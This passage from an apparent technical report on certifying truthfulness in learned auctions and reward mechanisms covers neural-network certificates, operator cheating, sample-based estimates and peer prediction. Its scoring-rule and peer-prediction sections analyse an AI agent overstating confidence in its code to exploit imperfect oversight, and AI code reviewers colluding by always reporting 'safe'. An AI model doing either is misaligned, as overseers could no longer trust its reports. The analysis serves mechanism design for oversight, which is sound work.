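Larger auctions take longer to certify. In the 2020 experiments, a certificate took 5 seconds on average for 3 bidders and 2 items, but 161 seconds for 2 bidders and 3 items. Extra items slow certification because they give the bidder more ways to lie. The largest auction that Curry and colleagues certified had 3 bidders and 3 items, well short of the 5 bidders and 10 items that RegretNet could already handle.

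### Certificates that cover every bid

Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, certify some learned single-item auctions for all possible values at once. They rely on Roger Myerson's result that a deterministic single-item auction is strategyproof if a winner who raises its bid still wins, and if the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won.

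The operator can satisfy the payment condition by computing the payment from the rule that picks the winner, so only that rule needs a certificate. For each bidder, the integer program searches for a winning bid and a higher losing bid, while all the other bids can take any values. It runs once for each rival who might win instead and once for the case in which nobody wins, so five bidders require 25 programs. If none finds a violation, the auction is strategyproof for every set of values.

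Suppose that, for some set of rival bids, a network sells the item to a bidder who bids between 0.4 and 0.6 or above 0.7, but not to one who bids between 0.6 and 0.7. A bidder with a value of 0.65 loses if it bids its true value. If it bids 0.5 instead, it wins at a price of 0.4 and gains 0.25.

Guo and colleagues can train the network further on such counterexamples. If that fails, they raise the price to the highest bid at which the bidder would lose, here 0.7, and treat any lower bid as a losing one. Calculating the new price requires solving a few more integer programs each time the auction runs. This repair guarantees strategyproofness but may reduce revenue.

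Training uses the probability distribution of bidders' values, which may be correlated. A mistake in this distribution would reduce revenue but wouldn't invalidate the certificate, because it covers every bid between 0 and 1.

The networks have to be tiny, with two layers of 20 units each, but their average revenue was within 0.3 percent of a theoretical upper limit with two bidders and within 0.9 percent with five. Guo and colleagues also built a fully strategyproof version of RegretNet with two layers of 50 units. Verifying it for five bidders took between 21 and 100 minutes.

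### Auctions that are truthful by construction

A designer can also choose a network that can represent only truthful auctions, so training can't produce any other kind. Dütting and colleagues give designs for special cases, including MyersonNet for auctions of one item. MyersonNet turns each bid into a score that never falls as the bid rises. The bidder with the highest score wins and pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

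This guarantee excludes some good auctions. Guo and colleagues give an example in which one bidder's value is either 1 or 0.5, with equal probability. A second bidder bids zero when the first bidder's value is 1 and slightly more than zero when it is 0.5. The best auction uses the second bidder's bid to charge the first bidder its full value, and earns 0.75 on average. In MyersonNet, a higher bid from one bidder can never lower the price for the other, so the auction can't earn more than about 0.5.

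For several items, *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) trains a generalised form of VCG. The auction has a list of possible allocations and chooses the one with the highest value of

Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ(*a*) + *b*(*a*),

where *v*ⱼ(*a*) is bidder *j*'s reported value for allocation *a*, *w*ⱼ is a weight for that bidder and *b*(*a*) is a bonus for that allocation. Bidder *i* pays the loss its presence causes in the rest of the total, divided by its own weight. The argument for VCG then applies unchanged.

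Training adjusts the weights, the bonuses and the list of allocations to raise revenue. With one bidder and one item, for example, a bonus of 0.5 for leaving the item unsold acts as a minimum price of 0.5. The auction is strategyproof whatever values training arrives at.

It may also earn less revenue. In tests by Lotan and colleagues, a 2023 method of this kind earned about 45 percent less than their own approach. Their approach kept nearly all of RegretNet's revenue but allowed small gains from lying.

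GemNet, a more flexible design from 2024, offers each bidder a menu of items and prices that depends only on the other bids. A bidder can't improve its own menu by lying, so it does best to report truthfully and let the auction pick its favourite option. But two bidders may pick the same item. As Guo and colleagues explain, GemNet adjusts prices to prevent such clashes on a grid of possible bids, then covers the bids in between by using a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change.

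### When the operator runs different rules

All these certificates apply to a written set of rules, but the software that runs the auction may differ from it. Some differences are harmless, such as the disagreement of about one part in a million that Curry and colleagues found between their integer program and the actual network. But programmers can also make mistakes when they implement a verified design. Barthe and colleagues describe earlier work that reduced this risk by generating auction software directly from an Isabelle specification, although that work verified basic properties such as non-negative prices, not truthfulness.

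An operator may also cheat, for example by inventing a second-highest bid in a second-price auction. If two bidders with uniformly distributed values bid truthfully, this can raise the seller's average revenue from 1/3 to almost 2/3. The bidders are really in a first-price auction, where the worst-case gain from lying is 1 rather than the certified 0.

*Credible Auctions* (2020), by Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li, proves the conflict between credibility and strategyproofness in one-shot sealed auctions mentioned earlier. It defines an auction as credible if the operator can't profit from breaking the rules in ways that no single bidder could detect. A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what it bid and would notice any other price.

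An ascending auction can be both credible and strategyproof because it takes bids over multiple rounds. The price rises until only one bidder remains, and each bidder does best by staying in until the price reaches what the item is worth to them. The seller could pretend that a rival is still bidding, but then the real bidder might drop out and leave the item unsold.

Whether that risk deters the seller depends on the starting price. Suppose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the last rival drops out at 0.2. The remaining bidder's value is then equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. If the seller pretends the rival is still bidding until the price reaches 0.5, the sale goes through with probability 0.5/0.8, and the seller earns about 0.31 on average instead of 0.2. If the bidding had started at 0.5, pushing the price past the last rival's exit would always lower the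 seller's expected revenue, so an auction with that starting price is credible.

*Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* (Ran Canetti, Amos Fiat and Yannai Gonczarowski, 2023) uses cryptography to hold an operator to its rules while letting it keep them secret. The operator publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the rules without revealing them. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the hidden rules are truthful and discloses nothing else about them. After the auction, another such proof shows that the outcome follows from those rules and the bids. This prevents the operator from switching rules, but it doesn't show that every bid came from a genuine buyer. A seller who can see the other bids before submitting a false one can still raise the price.

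In August 2024, in *United States v. Google*, a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search text advertising. The court found that Google had adjusted its advertising auctions to raise prices, in steps small enough for advertisers to mistake them for normal variation. One adjustment, called squashing, narrowed the gap between competing advertisers' scores, so the winner had to pay more to stay ahead.

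In a simplified auction for one advertising position, the operator's click predictions affect what the winner pays. Each advertiser's score is its bid per click multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would keep it in first place. Suppose two advertisers each bid $2, with predicted chances of 10 and 5 percent. The first wins and pays $1 per click. If the operator raises the second advertiser's prediction to 7.5 percent, the first still wins but pays $1.50.

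Google's real auctions sold several positions at once and were not strategyproof even before the changes. But the simplified auction is strategyproof with either prediction, as long as the predictions don't depend on the bids. Its certificate of truthfulness would remain valid after the change, even though the winner's price rose by half.

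## Estimating the gain from lying when true types cannot be seen

Advertisers in Google's auctions could not read the rules. Each saw only its own bids, the positions it won and the prices it paid. An outside inspector of a proprietary market often has similarly limited information, and even an inspector who has the code may not know what types of participant will take part. The safety argument then relies on data for two premises: that the bound holds for the rules in use, and that the types in the model match the participants' real types.

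### Sampling types and searching a grid

Interim gain, which a participant can expect when it knows only its own type, depends on the distribution of everyone else's types. Certifiers rarely know that distribution. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, show how to estimate the gain from samples of it instead. The certifier needs *N* sampled sets of the other participants' true types and a way to calculate the mechanism's result for any reports. For each participant, it does the following:

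1. It lays a grid of evenly spaced points over the participant's possible types.
2. It takes one grid point as the true type and another as the report, calculates the gain from that lie against each of the *N* samples, and averages the results.
3. It repeats this for every pair of grid points and keeps the largest average.

The certifier then adds a margin for error, because the samples may be unrepresentative and the grid may skip over a profitable lie.

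The sampling part of the margin has to hold for every possible lie, because the search picks whichever lie looks best. Its size depends on how complicated the utility functions are, and they are simple for a first-price auction of one item. For such an auction with two bidders, values between 0 and 1 and 99 percent confidence, the formula gives a margin of about 0.16 for 10,000 samples and 0.018 for a million.

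A grid search can miss the entire gain from lying when rivals' values bunch together between grid points. Suppose a bidder with a value of 1 faces one rival, and the grid contains only the bids 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If four sampled rival values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best bid on the grid is 0.5, which gains 0.25 on average, while the best of all possible bids gains almost 0.3. But if the four samples all lie between 0.775 and 0.85, bidding just over 0.85 gains almost 0.15, while the grid search finds no gain because bids of 0.75 or less always lose and a bid of 1 leaves no profit.

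For the single-item first-price auction, Balcan and colleagues prove that the estimate differs from the true interim gain by at most an amount of order

(*n* + 1/κ)/√*N*,

up to logarithmic factors. Here *n* is the number of bidders, *N* is the number of samples, and κ is an upper limit on the probability density of each bidder's value. Values spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a κ of 1, and values spread evenly over an interval a tenth as wide have a κ of 10. Since κ can't be below 1 on this scale, 1/κ adds little to the error. Bunching matters more for the grid, whose spacing must be about 1/(κ√*N*).

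Because of the square root, cutting the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many samples. The logarithms raise that number slightly, which is why the margin above fell by a factor of only 8.5. Selling more items requires far more samples. With ℓ items and bids on every bundle, (*n* + 1)^(2ℓ)√ℓ replaces *n* in the formula. For two bidders and three items that is about 1,260 instead of 2, so the same guarantee would take over 100,000 times as many samples.

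Balcan and colleagues don't estimate the worst-case ex post gain, and stress that samples can't measure it. If a combination of types that occurs once in a million draws allows a huge gain, 10,000 samples will miss it 99 percent of the time. No number of samples would reveal a combination that never occurs in the sampled population, but it still counts fully towards the worst case.

### Cancelling auctions that look risky

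A seller who uses a learned auction may want to limit the gain from lying in each sale, not just on average. Lotan and colleagues add a rule for accepting or rejecting each auction. A second neural network uses the bids to predict the most any bidder could gain by lying. Since the prediction may be wrong, the seller first tests the network on held-out auctions with known bids and true values.

For each held-out auction, the seller subtracts the network's predicted gain from the actual gain. It then sorts the differences and, for 99 percent confidence with 10,000 held-out auctions, takes the 9,901st smallest, *q*. It accepts a new auction only if the predicted gain plus *q* is within the chosen limit. The confidence level holds even if the network predicts badly, but the seller then rejects more auctions.

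| Bidders and items | Largest gain without the rule | Chosen limit | Largest gain when accepted | Auctions accepted | Average revenue, without and with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 89% | 0.93, 0.92 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.164 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 94% | 1.41, 1.38 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.121 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 93% | 2.93, 2.67 |

The revenue figures with the rule appear to cover only accepted auctions. If a rejected auction earns nothing, revenue in the smallest setting falls to about 0.82.

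The proof bounds the chance that an auction is both accepted and exceeds the limit. At 99 percent confidence, that chance is at most 1 percent. If the rule accepts nine auctions in ten, at most about 1.1 percent of the accepted auctions can exceed the limit. If it accepts only one in fifty, up to half of the accepted auctions can exceed it.

The rule also creates an incentive to lie. When truthful bids would lead to a rejection, nobody gets anything. A bidder who guesses this can alter its bid just enough for the sale to go ahead, and its gain is its entire profit. Lotan and colleagues calculate gains for the learned auction without the rule, so their limit doesn't cover this lie.

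### Watching and querying a black box

*Passive Verification of the Strategyproofness of Mechanisms in Open Environments* (Kang and Parkes, 2006) proposes a check that doesn't need anyone's true type. The verifier is a program that sits between the participants and the mechanism, records reports, outcomes and payments, and can veto a result. It relies on the fact that, in a strategyproof mechanism, the other participants' reports fix a price for each outcome, and the mechanism gives a participant whichever outcome is best for its reported type at those prices.

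In an example adapted from the paper, an auction sells two identical units, and a bidder's rival reports that one unit is worth 4 to it and two are worth 9. The bidder reports values of 5 and 9, gets one unit and pays 5. Later, against the same rival report, the bidder reports 5.5 and 10, gets both units and pays 10. A bidder whose true values were 5.5 and 10 would make no profit from this, but by repeating the earlier report it would get one unit for 5 and make a profit of 0.5. The auction is therefore not strategyproof, and the verifier vetoes the second result.

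Neither report needs to be true, because strategyproofness covers every possible type and fails if even a hypothetical participant would gain by lying. For the same reason, the verifier never rejects a strategyproof mechanism, however dishonest the participants are.

Approval is much slower than rejection because it requires the verifier to observe every combination of reports. With three bidders and 125 possible types each, there are nearly two million combinations. The memory required also grows exponentially with the number of participants, but declaring which reports affect the mechanism's prices can reduce it. For a second-price auction with four bidders and ten possible values, this cuts the number of price lists from 1,000 to 10.

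Participants can get some protection before the verifier finishes. If the verifier's data already include a participant's true type together with the reports the others are now making, and the result passes the check, that participant does best by reporting truthfully, even if the mechanism later turns out not to be strategyproof. However, Kang and Parkes assume a finite set of types and a fixed, deterministic mechanism that does not depend on which rival made which report. An auction whose prices keep changing even when the reports stay the same would not qualify.

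A tester who can submit whole sets of bids can look for informative ones instead of waiting for them to arrive. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) studies auctions in which a single number describes each bidder's type. Its tester looks for cases in which a bidder gets less by bidding more. It always passes a truthful mechanism and very probably rejects one that is far from truthful after on the order of *n*/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors.

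In that result, ε is the share of the mechanism's answers that would have to change to make it exactly truthful, not the gain from lying. With 30 bidders and an ε of 0.01, *n*/ε is 3,000. Finding one hidden violation can take on the order of 2ⁿ queries, which is over a billion for 30 bidders. A mechanism that passes the quick test may still let a bidder make a very large gain by lying on a rare set of bids.

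### Tests that a bidder can run

Most bidders can change only their own bids. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (Lahaie et al., 2018) presents experiments for an advertiser who wants to know whether an exchange really runs second-price auctions and whether it uses the advertiser's bids to set later minimum prices. The advertiser raises or lowers some bids slightly and compares the results.

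Many natural versions of this experiment fail, such as adding a fixed amount to every bid. Suppose half an advertiser's bids are $1 and half are $2.50. If there are no other bidders, the seller earns the most by setting a minimum price of $2.50, which brings in an average of $1.25 per sale attempt. If the advertiser adds $1 to every bid, the best minimum price falls to $2, because the seller now sells every time at that price. The advertiser could wrongly conclude that the seller rewards higher bids with a lower price.

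Random assignment can also fail. If the seller sets one minimum price per website, and the advertiser raises a random half of its bids on each site, both halves face the same new price, so comparing them does not reveal the change. The advertiser has to assign bid changes by the groups the seller uses to set prices, in this case whole websites. Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues add in *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* that a seller is harder to catch when its minimum prices also depend on other business rules.

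In *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, Deng and Lahaie (2019) reduce dynamic incentive compatibility to two conditions. Each auction must be truthful on its own, and a truthful bidder's expected profit now must not depend on its past bids. An advertiser can test both conditions on the same traffic, without knowing how the seller thinks advertisers weigh future profits.

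Another approach replaces the yes-or-no answer with an index, which Deng, Lahaie and colleagues introduced in *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020). Let *U*(*v*) be the expected profit of a bidder with value *v* who bids truthfully, and *x*(*v*) its chance of winning. For a 1 percent change in values, the index is approximately

(E[*U*(1.01*v*)] − E[*U*(0.99*v*)]) / (0.02 · E[*v* · *x*(*v*)]).

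In a truthful auction, a slightly higher value raises profit by the increase times the chance of winning, so the index is 1. In a first-price auction, a truthful bidder never makes a profit, so the index is 0. The index measures the benefit of shading all bids by a small, equal percentage, so an index of 1 doesn't rule out a profitable large lie.

*Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing* (Deng, Lahaie and colleagues, 2021) applies the index to a seller who runs second-price auctions but sets each period's minimum price from the previous period's bids. Each auction would pass a test of truthfulness on its own. Yet under many such pricing rules, the index falls in proportion to the revenue from the minimum price. If that revenue equals 20 percent of the value the bidder would win without a minimum price, the index is 0.8.

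### Why logged reports cannot stand in for types

An advertiser can use these tests because it knows its own values, but a platform sees only bids. Balcan and colleagues' method needs samples of true types, and the acceptance rule needs past auctions with known values, while a market's logs contain only reports. Those reports equal true types only if participants tell the truth, which is what the certifier is trying to establish.

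Treating reports as types can completely hide the gain from lying. In the earlier example, 100 buyers all value a product at $1.25 but keep its price at one cent by claiming to value it at one cent. The log then contains only one-cent reports. A buyer who really valued the product at one cent couldn't gain by lying, so a certifier who treats the reports as true values measures a gain of zero, even though each buyer actually gains 99 cents by lying.

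A less extreme case is the first-price auction with two bidders, where each bids half its value. The bids run from 0 to 0.5, and a certifier who mistakes them for values finds a largest interim gain from lying of 1/8 instead of 1/4. Showing that the mechanism is approximately truthful wouldn't justify using its logs either, since an agent can tell a very large lie for a small gain.

Deng and colleagues could not see true values in their own data, which came from an exchange that ran first-price auctions, so they used the bids as if they were values in simulated second-price auctions. They argue that only the shape of the distribution matters for their index, and that bids have a similar shape to values if a bidder multiplies all its values by the same factor. This is reasonable for bidders who do that, but it would fail for the 100 buyers, whose values cannot be inferred from their reports.

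Auction logs are more reliable for finding faults than for ruling them out. *On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* (2021) describes a common platform test that replays logged auctions with one bid multiplied by factors from 0.2 to 2. The test checks whether raising a bid ever makes an advertisement lose its place in the final stage. Any failure is real whatever the advertiser's true value, but the failure rate applies only to the bids in the log.

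### Ways to recover or avoid true values

**Inferring values from bids.** If a certifier knows how participants turn values into bids, it can work backwards. In a first-price auction, a bidder with value *v* who bids *b* expects (*v* − *b*) · *G*(*b*), where *G*(*b*) is the chance that every rival bids less than *b*. If *b* is the best bid, the derivative is zero, which gives

*v* = *b* + *G*(*b*)/*g*(*b*),

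where *g* is the derivative of *G*. With bids spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, *G*(*b*)/*g*(*b*) is *b*, so the formula correctly doubles each bid. Balcan and colleagues cite related work by Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov, who use equilibrium bids in one auction to estimate what another would earn.

The method assumes that bidders have already found their best replies. Suppose two AI agents are still learning and bid 80 percent of their values. Their bids run from 0 to 0.8, but the formula still doubles them, so every inferred value is 60 percent too high. Inference is impossible if participants with different values all make the same report.

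**Assigning values to test participants.** An experimenter can tell participants what an item is worth to them and pay them accordingly. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, review many experiments that check whether mechanisms designed to elicit the truth do so with real people, who may reason imperfectly or have unusual preferences. A developer could assign values to copies of a bidding agent for far less money. The results apply to real use only if the agent treats an assigned value as it would a customer's real one.

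A tester can measure the gain itself, rather than how participants behave, by directly controlling a test bidder's reports. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka, 2019) estimates the gain for a bidder with a known value by trying different bids in live auctions. It also addresses the harder problem of finding the largest gain over all the values a bidder might have. Neither method requires knowing the rivals' values, because the test bidder competes against their actual bids.

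The result can therefore differ from interim gain, which assumes truthful rivals. For example, in the two-bidder first-price auction, the result would be twice the interim gain if the rival bid half its value. The method also assumes that competition in each auction comes from the same distribution, so a measurement may be out of date once rivals change their strategies.

**Bounding the worst case.** A proof that bounds the gain from lying for every set of types requires no type distribution or data about participants. Examples are a completed passive verification and the network certificates in the previous section that cover every bid. The certifier still has to list the possible types correctly and know that the rules won't change. The bound may also be too loose to use. For the two-bidder first-price auction, it is 1, while the interim gain is 1/4.

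### When AI agents replace the population

A sample-based certificate applies to the population that supplied the samples. Suppose a certifier studies a first-price auction between two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. Against a truthful rival, a bidder with a value of 1 does best by bidding 0.9. It wins half the time, so its gain from lying is 0.05, and no other type can gain more. With many samples of true values, the certifier certifies the auction at slightly above 0.05.

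AI agents then make bidding worthwhile for customers with any value between 0 and 1. The interim gain rises to 1/4, five times the old figure, even though the auction's code has not changed. Lotan and colleagues say their guarantee is limited by such changes in the bidding population and by errors in the values used for calibration.

A partial replacement does less damage when there are few bidders. If one rival in ten is new, the gain in this example is about 0.054. More generally, suppose each of *m* rivals is new with probability *s*, independently of the others. Let ε be the certified bound for the old population and *G* a bound on the worst-case gain. The gain is then at most

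(1 − *s*)^*m* · ε + (1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*) · *G*,

because the old certificate applies only when all the rivals are old. With nine rivals and *s* at 0.1, at least one is new 61 percent of the time, so the bound depends mostly on *G*.

Agents built on the same model may also make similar estimates of an item's value, but Balcan and colleagues assume independent types when they estimate interim gain. Their ex ante version allows correlated types, but its guarantee is weaker because it also averages over the participant's own type. Fresh samples can correct for a new distribution, but a million samples from one stable population may be hard to collect if developers update their agents every few months.

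Many advertisers now give an automated bidding program a budget or a target cost per sale, and the program tries to win as much value as it can within that limit instead of maximising profit. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) shows that a second-price auction is then no longer truthful for the advertiser, who can sometimes gain by giving the program a lower budget or target than the real one.

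*Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) compares market equilibria before and after one bidder changes its target cost. For a quarter of the bidders tested, a 4 percent change in the target raised or lowered their utility by more than 15 percent. The largest gain was 45 percent and the largest loss was 46 percent. More samples of advertisers' values would not restore the old certificate, because advertisers now report a budget or a target, and the certifier has to measure the gain from misreporting it.

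## Rewarding truth when nobody can check the outcome

The safety argument's third premise is that a mechanism can tie an agent's reward to the truth. A proper scoring rule does this for forecasts by scoring them once the outcome is known. A service contract can do it by basing payment on the quality delivered.

Suppose a customer offers delivery services two contracts. One pays a flat $100, and the other pays $130 but deducts $200 if the delivery is late. A service that is on time 90 percent of the time expects $110 from the second contract and chooses it. One that is on time 80 percent of the time expects only $90 and takes the flat fee. The choice reveals how reliable each service is, but only if the customer notices late deliveries. If half of them go unnoticed, the less reliable service also expects $110 from the second contract and chooses it too.

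Scoring rules have the same weakness. Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.8 that its code is sound. If the code is faulty, the overseer finds the fault only half the time, and it records the code as sound unless it finds one. The overseer will then record the code as sound with probability 0.9, so the agent maximises its expected score by stating 0.9. Similarly, if people dispute an outcome, a forecaster does best to predict the ruling of whoever settles the dispute.

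Missing outcomes also weaken the penalty for lying. If the overseer learns the outcome in only one case in a hundred, and scores the agent only then, the expected penalty for any lie falls by a factor of 100. For a given outside stake, the bound on the error in the agent's forecast is then ten times as large. Long delays can have a similar effect, since a developer may retire the model before the outcome is known.

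### Forecasts that change what happens

Most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. A forecast that does affect the event is called performative. For example, a published warning that a bank may fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money.

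Suppose the bank fails with probability 0.2 + 0.4*q* if an analyst publishes a forecast of *q*. The only accurate forecast is 1/3, because the probability of failure is then also 1/3. Under the quadratic score described earlier, the analyst's expected score is 1 − *p* + 2*pq* − *q*², where *p* is the probability of failure after the forecast. A forecast of 1/3 has an expected score of about 0.78, but a forecast of zero has one of 0.80, even though the bank then fails with probability 0.2. The false forecast scores higher because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

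Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it matches the forecaster's beliefs after publication. They show that the forecast with the highest expected score is generally not a fixed point. For events with two possible outcomes, they prove that a suitable scoring rule can bring this forecast as close to a fixed point as the designer likes if the forecast's influence on the outcome is bounded, but that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

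One rule that works for the bank pays the analyst e^(*Kq*) · (1/*K* + 1 − *q*) for a forecast *q* if the bank fails and e^(*Kq*) · (1/*K* − *q*) if it survives. When *K* is 20, the analyst's expected payment is highest at a forecast of about 0.367, and the bank then fails with probability 0.347. But the same small error costs the analyst about 485 million times as much when the true probability is near 1 as when it is near 0. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

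Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Suppose engineers review any code that an agent rates below 0.9, and the review raises the probability that the code is sound from 0.8 to 0.95. If the agent states 0.8, the review makes the true probability 0.95. If it states 0.95, the engineers skip the review and the true probability stays at 0.8. A certifier can't calculate the gain from lying, because there is no truthful report to compare with a lie.

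The overseer could keep the forecast sealed until the outcome is known, but then couldn't use it to decide which code to review. UK AISI lists as an open problem what overseers should want to reward when a report changes the probability it describes.

### Values that depend on other participants' information

An agent may also know something that affects what an outcome is worth to others. Suppose two agents want the same hour on a server. The first agent values it at between $4 and $6, and only that agent knows the exact figure. It also knows whether the server has a fault that would affect only the second agent's work. The second agent values the hour at $8 without the fault and $2 with it, so the hour should go to the second agent if there is no fault and to the first if there is one.

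The fault doesn't affect the first agent's payoff, so the agent will report truthfully whether or not there is a fault only if it is indifferent between the two reports. If the operator pays it $5 for reporting no fault, an agent that values the server at $5 is indifferent. One that values it at $6 would rather claim a fault and keep the server, while one that values it at $4 would rather deny any fault and take the money. If the operator instead pays whatever value the agent reports, the agent will overstate its value.

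A flat payment of $5 is still approximately truthful, because no type of agent gains more than $1 by lying. But when an agent with a value of $6 falsely claims a fault, the second agent loses an hour that it values at $8.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, prove that this problem is general. If an agent has information that matters for the best choice but affects only others' payoffs, no efficient mechanism, with or without outside subsidies, can be even Bayesian incentive compatible.

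The problem usually remains when the information also affects the agent's own payoff. In a truthful mechanism, the probabilities of the possible outcomes determine how an agent's expected utility changes with each piece of its information. These rates of change must be consistent with one another. If an agent's information has more than one dimension, the probabilities needed for efficiency almost never produce consistent rates. In one example, no truthful mechanism is efficient, however slightly an agent's value depends on the other agent's information.

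Jehiel and Moldovanu's impossibility results have exceptions. They construct an efficient truthful mechanism for agents whose information is a single number, provided the values satisfy a monotonicity condition. The impossibility results also assume that agents' information is independent. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) discusses a stronger later result by Jehiel, Moldovanu and two co-authors. If truth must remain each agent's best reply to the others' truthful reports even when the agent knows their information, then in almost all such settings the only deterministic rules that work are those that always choose the same outcome.

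**Mezzetti's two-stage mechanism.** Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, shows that efficiency is possible if the operator can delay the payments:

1. Agents report their information, and the mechanism chooses the best outcome for those reports.
2. Agents observe their own payoffs from that outcome and report them. Each agent then receives the total of the others' reported payoffs, minus an amount that its own reports can't affect.

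Before that deduction, the first agent in the server example receives whatever the second says the hour was worth. If there is no fault, the first agent gets $8 for saying so, which is more than the hour is worth to it. If there is a fault, denying it would earn the agent only $2, so it does better to report the fault and use the server itself. Telling the truth is now strictly best for the first agent, whatever its value.

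The weak point is the second agent's later report, which affects only the first agent's payment, so the second agent neither gains nor loses by lying. If it always claims $8, perhaps in return for a share of the payment, the first agent will deny every fault. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) notes that truth-telling in Mezzetti's mechanism is an ex post equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, so each agent's incentive to be truthful depends on the others being truthful. The second agent must also be able to observe its payoff, and an agent that buys a dataset might not learn for years what it was worth.

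### Paying reviewers for agreement

If an operator can never observe the outcome, it can compare reports with one another, a method called peer prediction. Suppose two AI reviewers read the same code file, which is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each independently reaches the right conclusion 80 percent of the time, and the operator pays each 1 if their reports agree.

If both reviewers report truthfully, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so each earns 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 on average. Against a truthful partner, a reviewer that always says "safe" earns 0.5, and one that reverses its conclusions earns 0.32. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and the interim gain from lying is zero.

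But if both reviewers always say "safe", each earns 1. This is also an equilibrium, because a reviewer that switches to reporting truthfully earns only 0.5. Suppose a reviewer thinks its partner is truthful with probability *p* and otherwise always says "safe". It does best to report truthfully only if *p* is above about 0.74.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. Their method treats each report as a forecast of the partner's report and scores it with a proper scoring rule. In the example, a report of "safe" implies a 0.68 probability that the partner will also say "safe". *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that the designer has to know how reviewers' observations are correlated. Even with that knowledge, under the quadratic score, two truthful reviewers earn about 0.78 each, while two that always say "safe" earn about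 0.90 each.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks participants to answer a question and predict how others will answer it, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes it as the first method for a single question that doesn't require the designer to know the distribution of answers.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that every peer-prediction mechanism has at least one uninformative equilibrium. If two participants answer a single yes-or-no question and report nothing else, any mechanism that makes truthful reporting an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than truthful reporting.

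### Using several tasks to remove the advantage

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh avoided this problem in 2013 by giving reviewers several files. The operator secretly chooses one file that both have reviewed and pays each reviewer 1 if their reports on it agree. It then compares one reviewer's report on a second file with the other's report on a third, and deducts 1 from each reviewer if those match. The deduction offsets the reward for agreement that would occur by chance.

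| First reviewer | Second reviewer | Pay for agreement alone | Pay with deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Truthful | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Always "safe" | Truthful | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reverses its conclusions | Truthful | 0.32 | −0.18 |
| Always "safe" | Always "safe" | 1 | 0 |
| Reverses its conclusions | Reverses its conclusions | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| "Safe" if the file has an even number of lines | Same rule | 1 | 0.50 |

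Paying reviewers for exact agreement can reward lying when there are more than two possible answers. A reviewer who thinks a file deserves 2 out of 5 may expect the other reviewer to give it a 1, 2 or 3. Both can then earn more by agreeing to report 1 whenever they think the grade is 1 or 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer grades from online courses. The condition that makes exact agreement safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more than three.

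Their correlated agreement mechanism instead treats two answers as matching if they occur together more often than chance would predict. For answers *i* and *j*, let

Δᵢⱼ = P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*) · P(*j*),

where P(*i*, *j*) is the probability that the first reviewer observes *i* and the second observes *j* on the same file. In the code example, Δ is 0.09 for each matching pair and −0.09 for each mismatched pair. Truthful reviewers earn the sum of all the positive entries, here 0.18, and no other strategies can earn more. If either reviewer ignores what it observes, the positive and negative entries cancel out and both earn zero.

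Shnayder and colleagues call this property informed truthfulness. It allows other strategies to earn as much as truth, as long as they use the evidence. For example, if "ape" and "monkey" are correlated with the same answers, a reviewer loses nothing by reporting "ape" for both. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that truth is strictly best if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations. The designer has to know these patterns but not the exact probabilities.

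A designer who doesn't know the pattern can estimate it from the reports. With enough tasks, it is likely that no strategies will earn over ε more than truthful reporting. For *n* possible answers, this takes on the order of *n*³/ε² tasks, apart from a factor that depends on the confidence level. With five grades and an ε of 0.05, this is about 50,000 tasks, ignoring constants.

The guarantee relies on several further assumptions:

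- The files look alike to the reviewers before they read them, and the quality of one reveals nothing about another.
- Reviewers don't know which files will count for the bonus or the deduction.
- They care only about their average payment. A reviewer that the operator drops after any negative score might prefer a lower average with less risk. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* addresses this by making truth at least as likely as any other strategy to reach every possible score.
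- They base their reports on the evidence the designer intended.

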